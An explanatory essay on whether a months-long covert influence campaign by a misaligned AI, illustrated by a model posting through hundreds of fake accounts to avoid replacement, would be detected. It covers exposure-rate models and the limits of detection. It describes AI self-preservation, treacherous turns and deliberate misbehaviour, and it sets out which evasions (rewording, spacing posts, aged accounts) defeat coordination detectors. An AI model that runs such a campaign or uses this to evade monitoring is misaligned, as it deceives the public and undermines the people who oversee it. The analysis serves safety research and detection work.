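# Would a long AI influence campaign be detected, and would its exposure serve as a warning?

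## What the argument claims and what its terms mean

An influence campaign is a series of actions, over weeks or longer, meant to shift what people believe or decide while hiding who is behind them. Governments and political groups ran such campaigns long before AI, and many now use AI to write the posts. People who study the risks of advanced AI worry that an AI system could run a campaign for its own aims. Some of them are a little reassured that changing minds takes months of activity in places where others can see it. They think someone might well catch the first AI systems that try, and that the scandal would warn everyone before a more capable system came along.

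In a hypothetical case, a company plans to replace one of its AI models with a newer one. The old model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and one of those aims is to stay in use. It has internet access and a way to pay for things. For six months it posts through a few hundred social media accounts, posing as loyal customers on some and as engineers with doubts about the replacement on others. It uses a few accounts to write to journalists. Would anyone notice? If so, would the discovery matter, or would the platform delete the accounts and everyone forget about it?

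The target is realistic. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire its model GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, it said it had withdrawn the model once before and brought it back after feedback from some paying users. As far as anyone has shown, those customers and their preferences were real, but the episode suggests that users' opinion can keep an old model running for a while.

### Who runs the campaign

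In an AI-assisted operation, people run the campaign and use AI as a tool for writing, translating or planning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one. Operators who were very likely in Russia asked ChatGPT, in Russian, for comments promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community in Israel whose "sovereignty index" made Russia look good. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the institute's website, 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet rather than written with ChatGPT. *Cheap Tricks*, a review of several known operations by Graphika, a firm that investigates online networks, found that AI had made such campaigns faster and larger but that the quality of the content had stayed low.

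In an AI-run campaign, AI agents (systems that take many steps towards a goal on their own) plan the campaign and run it day to day. The campaign may serve a person's aims or the AI's. Olejnik's *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* describes a campaign inside a simulated social network, with 10,000 simulated users and 1,000 AI operators under an AI manager. People chose which beliefs to shift and set the limits, and the AI system chose the individual actions. Compared with runs in which the campaign was inactive, the simulated users' trust in Russia rose in one experiment and their trust in public institutions fell in another. Because the users were simulated, the results are evidence about whether AI agents can carry out a campaign from start to finish, but not about how real people would react.

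### The treacherous turn and the warning shot

A treacherous turn is the moment when a misaligned AI that has behaved well while weak acts against people because it expects to succeed. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical period of years in which smarter systems keep turning out to be safer. Automated cars crash less as they improve, military robots hit fewer bystanders, and everyone concludes that intelligence brings safety. Then a much more capable system passes all its tests, and its developers release it. Passing could not show that the system was safe, because a hostile but patient AI would pass the same tests as a friendly one. Bostrom adds that an AI might even malfunction on purpose, in some reassuring way, so that engineers place more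 trust in a successor with similar goals.

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that reveals a danger early enough for people to act on it. Some writers count only real-world harm and exclude laboratory tests. To be useful here, a warning shot must come before the treacherous turn, from a system too weak or too careless to win. If every misaligned AI behaves like the one in Bostrom's story, no such event will come. According to the argument, an influence campaign could be an exception, because a weak misaligned AI would have reason to run one but could not do so quickly or in private.

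### Why persuasion takes repetition

The exception depends on persuasion being slow, which it mostly is. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that their contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. A conversation with an AI does far more at first, but the effect fades. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that one text conversation moved people's agreement with a political position by 12.9 percentage points. When the researchers asked again, typically ten months later, 1.9 points remained. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of the effect survived one month. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*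 (2026), a five-minute chat created warmth between political opponents, but most of it was gone within a week. So a campaigner who needs people to hold an opinion on the day of a distant decision has to keep persuading them. Trust also builds slowly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had people use a new chatbot for four weeks before any persuasion began, and their average trust in it rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

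But a long campaign can achieve very little. After those four weeks, Velez and colleagues had the chatbot slip in arguments against some users' views on universal basic income whenever a conversation gave it an opening. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open, deliberate conversation on the subject moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many conversations containing these arguments as users who gave it fewer, but they were no more persuaded. The experiment tested passing remarks by a single chatbot, and hundreds of accounts that make an opinion look popular may work differently.

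An AI can influence some decisions without a long campaign. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who had talked with an AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. If the old model in the example needed only one manager's vote next Tuesday, one persuasive conversation on Monday might be enough, and observers would not have six months of activity to examine.

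### Detection, attribution and response

Exposing a campaign takes three steps. Detection means noticing it, attribution means establishing who or what is behind it, and response means acting on that knowledge. Each step can succeed or fail largely independently of the others.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) recounts an example from Reddit, a discussion site. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to post more than 1,500 AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. AI models guessed users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their old posts so that replies could be tailored to those traits. Because people designed and ran the experiment, it was an AI-assisted operation. According to the researchers' draft, which iAfrica quoted, forum users "never raised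 concerns that AI might have generated the comments". The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers, who wrote to them after it had ended. Reddit's chief lawyer said that the company had not known either, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported.

*We can't tell if we're being persuaded* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) points out that Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts. It is unclear whether it did so before it learned from a confession who was behind them. If the removals came first, Reddit's systems caught most of the fake accounts, but nobody at the company realised that they belonged together. After the confession, Reddit responded vigorously, banning all the accounts and preparing legal demands.

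In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI detected the activity by itself but could only partly attribute it. It traced the ChatGPT users to Russia with some confidence, but could not determine their connection to a few people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute. In an AI-run campaign, investigators would also have to work out whose aims the campaign served, which is harder. If they found the old model's accounts, they would have good reason to suspect a rival company or a group of devoted customers. They could detect the campaign and shut it down without learning that an AI had started it.

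### The five premises

The hopeful argument, set out in full, has these premises:

1. Long campaigns leave more traces than single acts. A trace is any record that an observer could use, such as a post, its timing, a link, a payment, a log or a witness.
2. Someone collects those traces and reads them.
3. AI systems will be able to run campaigns before they can hide them.
4. Some misaligned system will try in that interval.
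5. People will recognise the exposed attempt as a danger from AI, and respond.

The exposure rate is the chance that a campaign still hidden at the start of a period is found during that period. Statisticians call the continuous-time version the hazard. Platforms use "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for groups of accounts that work together while misleading people about who they are. A coordination detector is a method for finding accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent.

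The argument concludes that an exposed campaign will serve as a warning shot before any treacherous turn, and it needs all five premises to get there. If six months of posting leaves no more evidence than a single act, the slowness of persuasion doesn't make a campaign easier to detect. Even if there is more evidence, it can't serve as a warning if it sits unread on a company's servers. If AI systems learn to hide campaigns as soon as they can run them, there will be no period in which to catch one. If there is such a period but every misaligned system is patient enough to wait until it can hide its campaign, there will be none to catch. Finally, if investigators expose a campaign but blame it on a foreign government, people will be no more worried about AI than they were before.

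A warning might still come from something else, such as an AI caught stealing money, but this argument would not be a reason to expect it. People can also easily overestimate how likely a chain of plausible steps is. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and 33 percent may be too low because many misaligned systems might attempt a campaign and exposing one could be enough, though whatever hides one campaign would probably hide others too.

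Both parts of the premise about timing have some support. Olejnik's simulation suggests that AI agents can already run a campaign, at least against an artificial audience. On hiding one, Kokotajlo (2020) guessed in *Persuasion Tools*, an essay he labelled speculation, that AI persuasion would improve slowly and that defences would improve along with it, which would leave time for clumsy attempts.

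### The opposing view

Those who reject the argument can accept that campaigns leave traces but deny that the traces lead to exposure in time. They point to covert operations that stayed hidden for years. Six months is short by comparison. The Burke Institute's website left a trace when it called Germany's "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", after the Slavic word for a traffic light, yet OpenAI published its findings about eighteen months after the institute registered the site. The Zurich researchers chose their own end date and then announced themselves, so nobody knows how long they could have continued.

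The traces themselves may be of little use. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *IO Factory*, the technical paper behind the simulation, that no one can identify such a campaign from isolated messages. Each visible piece may look ordinary: a plausible post, a familiar account, a real person repeating something they read. The campaign is revealed by the pattern across many accounts over time. Outside researchers often lack the data to see that pattern, and it may become clear only after the campaign has ended. On this view, a longer campaign produces more material, but most of it has nothing visibly wrong with it.

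A careful AI might choose persuasion because, as *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* argues, people would notice an attempt to build a drone factory or a biological laboratory. It might not need fake accounts. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* imagines a politician's trusted AI adviser planting one false suspicion among much good advice. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* considers AI systems that gradually shift human values through persuasion and culture. If these systems argued openly, their efforts would fall outside the definition of an influence campaign, and there would be no secret to expose.

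If Bostrom is right, the AI systems able to win are also the ones able to wait, so the ones exposed would mostly be weaker, and people might not take their exposure seriously. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a book urging a halt to advanced AI development, argues that warning shots have already occurred. It says that AI models have deceived their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that little changed. It also predicts that companies would explain away a disaster caused by a weaker AI as misuse, or as proof that the AI needed to be smarter.

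The opposing view also faces a difficulty, because a hidden campaign must still work. The chatbot in the eight-week experiment was about as discreet as a persuader can be, and it changed very little. Even so, its users rated it slightly more biased, and slightly more intent on persuading them, than other participants rated the unmodified version. Velez and colleagues conclude that raising the subject more often or arguing harder would have made the effort easier to detect. An AI with hundreds of accounts has more options than one chatbot, but it would face a similar choice between avoiding notice and being effective.

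## Calculating how the risk of exposure grows with a campaign's length

Suppose the old model in the example could instead stay in use through a single act, such as secretly copying itself to an outside server, and that act had a 20 percent chance of being discovered. An influence campaign might have only a 2 percent chance of being discovered in any one week. Whether the campaign is less likely to be discovered than the single act depends on how many weeks it lasts and whether the weekly chance stays the same. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the rates for an AI-run campaign.

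### A constant exposure rate

If a campaign's chance of exposure each week is p, its chance of staying hidden is 1 − p for one week and (1 − p)ⁿ for n weeks. The chance of exposure within n weeks is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 2 percent a week, this comes to 19.9 percent after 11 weeks and 21.5 percent after 12, so the campaign becomes riskier than the single act in week 12. It reaches 41 percent after six months and 65 percent after a year.

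If the chance of exposure is the same every week, campaigns have a half-life, as radioactive atoms do. At 2 percent a week, investigators would expose half of all such campaigns in about 34 weeks, and half of the remainder in the next 34. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* calls this kind of process "memoryless", meaning that a campaign that has survived a year is just as likely to be exposed next week as one that began yesterday.

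At a lower weekly risk of exposure, the campaign compares much better with the single act. Its cumulative risk overtakes the single act's in week 45 if the weekly risk is 0.5 percent, and only after more than four years if it is 0.1 percent. Real secrets can last that long. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models conspiracies that collapse as soon as one member leaks, with rates based on three scandals. These include PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed after about six years, and the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis for 25 years. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, which implies a minimum risk of about 0.2 percent a week for PRISM and 0.05 percent for Tuskegee. At the minimum rate for PRISM, a six-month campaign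 would have a 6 percent risk of exposure.

Those rates cover only leaks by insiders, because Grimes left out discovery by outsiders. An AI-run campaign might have no human insiders, but outsiders would read its posts every day. The model's distinction between two kinds of secret is more useful here. A deception that needs constant upkeep also needs a steady supply of people who know about it. After a one-off event, nobody new has to learn the secret and those who know it gradually die, so the rate of leaks falls.

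Grimes first calculated that the total risk of a one-off event being exposed would rise for some decades and then decline. That was a mistake, because a later drop in the rate of exposure does not reduce the risk already accumulated. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the rate over the whole period, so the total either rises or levels off.

### Rates that fall or rise

If the exposure rate is 2 percent a week for the first 13 weeks and then halves every 13 weeks, the total risk never exceeds about 41 percent, even if the campaign runs forever. The sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on never exceeds 4, so all the later quarters together add only as much risk as the first. An endless campaign is therefore about as risky as six months at a constant 2 percent. If the rate instead falls smoothly each week, still halving every 13 weeks, the maximum risk is about 32 percent.

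The table compares these cases with a rate that starts low and doubles every quarter.

| Weekly exposure rate | After 13 weeks | After 26 weeks | After 52 weeks | With no end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 23% | 41% | 65% | approaches 100% |
| Starts at 2%, halves every 13 weeks | 23% | 33% | 39% | 41% |
| Starts at 0.5%, doubles every 13 weeks | 6% | 18% | 63% | reaches 100% |

With the doubling rate, the campaign is safer than the single act for the first six months and becomes riskier in week 28. With a halving rate, the starting risk matters most, and a campaign that starts below about 0.85 percent a week stays less risky than the single act however long it lasts.

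One reason to expect a rising rate is that platforms and payment companies store evidence. An investigator who gets a tip in month five can review what the accounts did in month one, perhaps with better tools than anyone had at the time. Stored records can also leak. Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* argues that secrets that intelligence agencies might once have kept for 25 years or more now come out well before that, and cites the 2015 theft of US government personnel records on 22 million people. It compares eras rather than the weeks of one campaign, but in both cases a record remains a risk for as long as it exists.

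The rate could also fall as accounts gain followers and an ordinary-looking history, because moderators tend to be most suspicious of new accounts. Operators can abandon and replace accounts too, which leaves investigators with several short histories instead of one long one.

A campaign may also end because it has succeeded. If the old model's campaign has a 2 percent chance of exposure and a 4 percent chance of success each week, exposure comes first only about one time in three. Exposure after the campaign has succeeded might still embarrass the company, but it would come too late to stop the campaign. Statisticians call exposure and success competing risks. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes treating the failures of AI agents as competing risks, and finds that evaluations seldom record the data needed to estimate the rates.

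### Evidence from removed accounts

Data from Twitter give only limited support to a falling rate. Pierri, Luceri and colleagues (2022), in *How does Twitter account moderation work?*, followed accounts that posted about Russia's invasion of Ukraine or the French presidential election. Among new accounts that Twitter later suspended, the median lifespan was one day. Older accounts and more active ones lasted longer, though accounts that survive longer may simply have more time to post. The one-day figure also excludes accounts that Twitter did not suspend, which were the large majority. In the Ukraine data, Twitter had suspended 14 percent of new accounts by late May 2022.

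*Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) found no link between how active an account was and whether it was removed. The study covered about 212,000 automated accounts used in attacks that pushed slogans onto Twitter's list of trending topics in Turkey. Roughly 40 percent of the accounts were gone by February 2023, and the share was about the same for accounts seen in one attack as for those seen in more than 20. If each attack had added to the risk of removal, the busiest accounts should have disappeared more often. Twitter seems instead to have removed accounts in occasional mass purges, and the operators quickly replaced them with others, many created long before. The attacks were still going on in April 2023, although Elmas and colleagues had twice reported the method to Twitter.

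The accounts in Turkey deleted their posts almost at once, so they are a poor guide to campaigns whose posts stay up. Removal was far more thorough among Chinese-language accounts on X. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 of these accounts as coordinated. X had suspended 97 percent of them, compared with 22 percent of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. Without suspension dates, though, these figures do not show whether the risk rose or fell as the accounts aged.

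All of these figures describe accounts, and a campaign can lose many accounts without anyone discovering it. They also combine very different cases. If half of all campaigns are crude, with a 3.5 percent chance of exposure each week, and half are careful, with a 0.5 percent chance, the average is 2 percent in the first week. A year later the average is about 1 percent, even though each campaign's weekly risk has stayed the same, because investigators have found most of the crude campaigns and only about one in six of those still hidden is crude.

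Researchers who study how reliably AI agents complete long tasks have met the same problem. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explored the idea that agents fail at a constant rate, so longer tasks fail more often because they have more steps at which something can go wrong. Its author, the philosopher Toby Ord, gave up that assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the rate drops during a task. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant rate, can produce the same decline in the average rate. Running each task several times helps to separate the two explanations. Investigators can't rerun a real influence campaign, so a falling average rate of exposure across campaigns is weak evidence that a patient AI would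 become safer from exposure with time.

### How small differences add up

Another approach is to calculate how quickly evidence accumulates. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for this, the sequential probability ratio test, for quality control in factories. An inspector examines items one at a time, without choosing the number in advance. After each item, the inspector multiplies the running odds that the batch is faulty by how many times more probable that result is from a faulty batch than from a sound one. The inspector stops once the evidence is strong enough to judge the batch, which is when the odds pass an upper or lower limit.

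For a suspected campaign, the items are posts, and an observer measures some feature of each one, such as its timing or wording, in standard deviations from the normal average. If the measurements follow a bell curve centred on 0 for ordinary posts and on d for the campaign's posts, a post that measures x changes the natural logarithm of the odds of a campaign by dx − d²/2. For campaign posts, x averages d, so each one adds d² − d²/2 = d²/2 on average. For ordinary posts, x averages 0, so each one subtracts d²/2 on average.

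At d = 0.1, the two bell curves overlap by 96 percent, and an observer judging a single post would be right 52 percent of the time. Each campaign post adds 0.005 to the log of the odds. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so an observer who starts at even odds needs about 1,400 posts to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. At d = 0.05, each post adds a quarter as much, so the observer needs about 5,500 posts.

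Starting from even odds is generous to the observer. If only one group of accounts in 10,000 is a campaign, the observer needs about 3,200 posts at d = 0.1 to become equally confident, a little more than twice as many as with even odds.

The same pattern holds when the measurements do not follow a bell curve. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) finds that the number of samples needed to tell AI writing from human writing grows in proportion to 1/δ², where δ is the distance between the two kinds of text. One post may be impossible to classify even when a few hundred posts from the same account can be classified. Detection is impossible in principle only if the two kinds of text have exactly the same distribution.

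Longer monitoring also increases the risk of falsely accusing a human. If a detector correctly classifies 99 percent of human texts, and an observer accuses an account as soon as one text is flagged, a human who writes 100 texts has a 63 percent chance of being accused. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Chen and Wang, 2024) avoids this problem with an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that an account's texts differ from human ones. If they do not differ, the gambler has no more than a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100 dollars. An observer who waits for that sum before accusing an account can therefore check after every post and still keep the chance of a false accusation to 1 percent or less. In the paper's experiments with AI-written news, identifying a source took about 100 texts at best, and around 300 when the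 settings had to be estimated.

If exposure depends on accumulating evidence, its rate starts near zero and then climbs. Suppose a campaign makes 100 posts a week at d = 0.1, and an observer starts at even odds and waits until the odds reach 1,000 to 1. The chance of reaching that threshold is roughly 1 percent in the first four weeks, a little over half by week 13 and 93 percent by week 26. This is compatible with the one-day lifespans on Twitter, because a platform may screen out clumsy new accounts at once and still need months to recognise a careful group.

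### The square-root limit

A campaign could try to stay below the observer's threshold by making each post weaker. Suppose a post's effect on readers is proportional to d, because posts that argue harder stand out more. Over n posts, the total effect is proportional to nd, while the total evidence is nd²/2. To keep the evidence at a fixed level E, the campaign has to set d to √(2E/n), which makes the total effect proportional to √(2En).

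The total push therefore grows only with the square root of the number of posts. With 1,400 posts at d = 0.1, it comes to about 140 units. With about four times as many posts (5,500) at d = 0.05, the evidence is the same and the push only doubles, to about 280 units. If the old model posted at a steady pace, it would need two years to achieve twice what it could in six months.

This result comes from the theory of hidden communication, in which a sender tries to reach a recipient without an observer noticing that there is any message. Andrew Ker published early work on it in 2006 and 2007, for messages concealed in files such as images. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) states that, at equal risk of detection, four times as much cover material hides only twice as much. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability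 of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved a version for noisy radio channels. A sender who exceeds the limit for long enough will either almost certainly be detected or fail to communicate reliably. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley trace both versions to the fact that the evidence from a small deviation grows with the square of the deviation. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (2015) later extended the limit to a broad class of channels, and Bouette, Luzzi and Wang (2024), in *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels*, extended it to more general kinds of noise.

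Applying the limit to persuasion is an analogy, and if anything it understates the campaigner's difficulty, because persuasion fades while stored evidence remains. An AI trying to influence a distant decision therefore has to keep its posts at a fairly steady strength rather than making them ever weaker, so the evidence grows in direct proportion to the campaign's length. This supports premise 1 better than a count of weeks does, because it gives a reason for the risk to keep growing.

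The weak point of this calculation is the link between push and d. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) warns that the square-root law depends on its assumptions, and that in some models the hidden message can grow in direct proportion to the cover. Likewise, a post might persuade people without being unusual in any way that an observer measures. A campaign has to push in one direction, and an observer could measure that, but hundreds of customers who sincerely like the old model would push in the same direction.

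### What the observer needs

The calculations assume an observer who knows what normal posting looks like. But honest groups differ from one another, so Chen and Wang's test can exclude differences below a chosen size. If honest groups can differ by 0.05 standard deviations, a campaign at d = 0.1 exceeds that difference by only 0.05, and exposing it takes 5,500 posts instead of 1,400. A campaign at d = 0.05 would never stand out, however much it posted. The calculations also treat each post as independent evidence. If all the posts are unusual for one shared reason, such as a news event, counting them separately overstates the evidence of a campaign.

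The observer must also link the posts to one source. If the old model has 300 accounts that each post once a day, an observer who knows they belong together has 1,400 posts within five days. An observer watching only one account would need almost four years to collect that many. If the 1,500 comments in the Zurich experiment on Reddit had differed from normal ones by d = 0.1, all of them together would have raised the odds by a factor of about 1,800, but the 44 or so from a typical account would have raised them by a factor of only 1.25.

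Finally, exposure depends on someone continuing to watch, or at least keeping records. The Turkish accounts deleted their posts before the slogans reached the trending list, so Elmas could study them only by recording posts live or using data that others had saved at the time. At least five studies treated one fake trend, a demand that Syrians leave the country, as the work of real users because the posts that started it had already been deleted.

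## Searching for coordinated accounts, and what AI-written text does to the search

An observer doesn't know at the start which accounts belong together. The old model's 300 accounts are mixed in with those of thousands of real customers, many of whom also like the old model, so the observer has to find the group before adding up its posts. If the observer already knew the group, a few days of posts would be enough to raise suspicion.

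### The search, step by step

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general procedure that many coordination detectors follow. The procedure starts with a guess about how the campaign behaves. An investigator who suspects that someone is faking customers of the AI company might guess that the fake accounts promote the same web pages. To check, they would collect every post about the model's retirement.

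The investigator then chooses a signal, which can come from the content of posts (identical sentences, links, images, hashtags), their timing, or the profiles behind them. Newer detectors also compare the meaning of posts. Combining signals makes a test stricter, since two accounts that share a link within the same minute are more suspicious than two that share it in the same month. The investigator has to leave out accounts with very few posts, because one shared link proves little.

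The next step is to link pairs of accounts that match, after correcting for how popular the items are and how often the accounts post. Popular items count for less, because thousands of people will share the company's own announcement. Posting volume matters because two accounts that each post a hundred times a day will often match by chance.

Researchers then set a threshold for how strong a link between two accounts must be to count. With a stricter threshold, they wrongly flag fewer genuine users but miss more of the campaign. In a study of images from the Hong Kong protests, Pacheco and colleagues kept only the strongest 1 percent of links. These joined 315 accounts into three clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them.

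Finally, people have to read what the accounts in each cluster posted, because similar behaviour can have an innocent cause. In data from the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest cluster on one day had 404 accounts, all posting the same sequences of hashtags. They were using an app called Backfire Trump, which sent President Trump a tweet on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, therefore distinguish coordinated inauthentic behaviour from coordinated behaviour, which they define as exceptional similarity between accounts, authentic or not. Their data on the 2019 British election could establish only that accounts behaved similarly, not whether they were authentic.

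Investigators often need outside information to go further. Meta began investigating one network after Google's analysts shared details of part of the network's activity, according to Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025). Meta then found links to an operation that OpenAI and Microsoft had reported the year before.

### How close in time two posts must be

A detector also needs a time limit within which two actions count as a match. Without one, it may link unrelated accounts, as *Temporal Nuances of Coordination Network Semantics* (2021) warns. Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, tried limits from ten seconds to one day on reposts from 14 known campaigns. With short limits, the clusters often consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts. Two of the campaigns were so tightly synchronised that such clusters appeared in more than 80 percent of the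 short intervals.

Two other campaigns, one from Armenia and one from Venezuela, hardly ever appeared when Panayiotou and colleagues set a short limit on the time between reposts. A longer limit revealed them, but the clusters then also included ordinary users who had reposted the same material. An investigator looking for a slow campaign therefore has to accept more false positives. An AI could exploit this by spacing out its posts, with one account making a point on Monday and another repeating it on Thursday.

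### Signals from one account's history

A single account's history can also suggest that it belongs to a campaign. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) studied 12,064 Reddit users, 99 of whom Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran covert propaganda accounts. The researchers ignored what the users wrote and looked only at the order of their actions, such as starting a thread or replying to a comment. The propaganda accounts tended to start threads and seldom replied to anyone. They were about twice as likely as ordinary users to post again within a minute, and more than three times as likely to go silent for over 72 hours.

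For crude accounts like these, most of the evidence was available almost immediately. With three actions per account, one simple method scored 91.4 percent on a measure that counts both missed propagandists and false accusations. With fifty actions it scored 94.4 percent, and complete histories did no better.

A change in an account's behaviour can also be a sign of manipulation, for example when a long-dormant account becomes busy or one that shared personal news begins posting links. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) wrote each account's history as a string of symbols, with one letter for a post, another for a reply and so on. They cut the string into sessions wherever the account had paused for more than an hour, and measured how much each session differed from the one before. Genuine users changed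 moderately. Some automated accounts hardly changed, while others changed drastically, possibly because someone had given them a new purpose.

Accounts in the same campaign also tended to change in similar ways. Across 32 campaigns on Twitter, a classifier trained on these patterns had an average F1 score of 0.88. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed accounts and false alarms. Detectors based on shared timing, hashtags and reposts scored 0.76, 0.56 and 0.53. On a network of 1,140 automated accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts promoting cryptocurrency scams, the behaviour-change method scored 0.94, but shared timing and shared reposts each scored 0.99. Those two methods scored so high because the accounts shared similar content and were active at noticeably different hours from human users, and using AI to write the posts did not hide either pattern.

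The old model can buy aged accounts and turn them into loyal customers, but their behaviour then changes abruptly, which a search can find. It can avoid that change by creating new accounts and keeping each one in character from the first day, but then it has to start well before the decision the campaign targets.

### What only the platform can see

Schneider and colleagues' classifiers consistently mistook three of the 99 propaganda accounts for ordinary users. All three mostly commented and replied, and nothing in their posts clearly pointed to a government. Reddit may have listed them by mistake, or it may have had evidence that outsiders lack, such as IP addresses, locations and device identifiers.

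Platforms can also see when and how people log in, and any payments they make. Rewording posts doesn't hide that 300 supposed customers connect from the same few machines or pay with the same card. An AI could spread its accounts across many devices and services, but each new supplier would keep its own records. This private data may be the best way to catch a careful campaign. But only the platform can search it, and outside researchers have lost access even to much of the public data they once used.

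### A test with AI-written campaigns

On a real platform, nobody knows for certain which accounts are coordinated, so it is hard to tell how many campaigns a detector misses. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by inserting invented campaigns into a copy of real data from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app on which a channel broadcasts to its subscribers. The channels had published 1.07 million messages between March and August 2025, roughly a fifth of them about the wars involving Israel, Gaza and Iran. Nothing from the experiment appeared on Telegram.

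Each invented campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. For each channel, an AI model imitated the voice of a real one and wrote ten ordinary posts a day in response to that day's headlines. Each channel mixed these with posts that pushed a fictional claim. Some claims named an invented organisation, such as a relief group that supposedly diverted aid convoys. Others were vague rumours, for instance that a new humanitarian corridor would soon open.

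Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried 20 campaign designs and generated each one three times. In some, all the channels posted the same text. In others, the AI reworded the claim for every channel, wrote the posts for half of the channels in Russian, or restated the claim in each channel's own voice. The posts appeared within five minutes of one another or were spread over six hours, and some campaigns included a shared link. Some ran in calm weeks and others during the Iran–Israel war of June 2025. In most campaigns each channel posted four times a day, and in two it posted only once.

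Five detectors then looked for the campaign channels:

- The identical-text detector counted posts with the same wording within an hour.
- The shared-link detector counted posts with the same web address within an hour.
- The timing detector looked for channels that posted in the same two-minute periods more often than their activity would predict.
- The similar-wording detector counted near-duplicates within six hours.
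- The similar-meaning detector used a language model that represents English and Russian sentences in the same numerical form, and counted posts with nearly the same meaning within six hours.

The table gives some of Antonakaki and Ioannidis's results for campaigns of ten channels. Each figure is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen campaign channel a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing would give a figure of 0.50.

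| Campaign design | Identical text | Shared link | Timing | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, posted together, with a link | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Half in Russian, spread over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
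| Vague rumour, reworded, spread out, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Vague rumour, each channel's own voice, spread out, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The identical-text detector was perfect against copied posts but no better than chance after an AI reworded them. The timing detector did well until the posts were up to six hours apart. An operator with a language model can defeat both at almost no cost, and can defeat the shared-link detector by leaving out the link. In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues suggested that a campaign might use GPT-2, an early language model, to paraphrase its messages. They expected the hashtags to still reveal the campaign, but an operator can leave those out too.

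Meaning was much harder to disguise. The similar-meaning detector found every campaign that posted four times a day, however the AI had worded, translated or timed the posts. If an analyst had reviewed as many top-ranked channels as the campaign contained, at least 87 percent of those reviewed would have belonged to the campaign. This is good evidence for the hopeful argument, because a campaign that can easily reword its posts still has to make the same point in them.

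At one post a day the detector was far less useful. The figure of 0.94 means that a typical campaign channel ranked as less suspicious than about 6 percent of the genuine ones, or nearly a dozen channels. When the AI had simply reworded the claim, on average only one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. When each channel used its own voice, the average was 0.3, so an analyst checking the top ten would usually have found no campaign channels.

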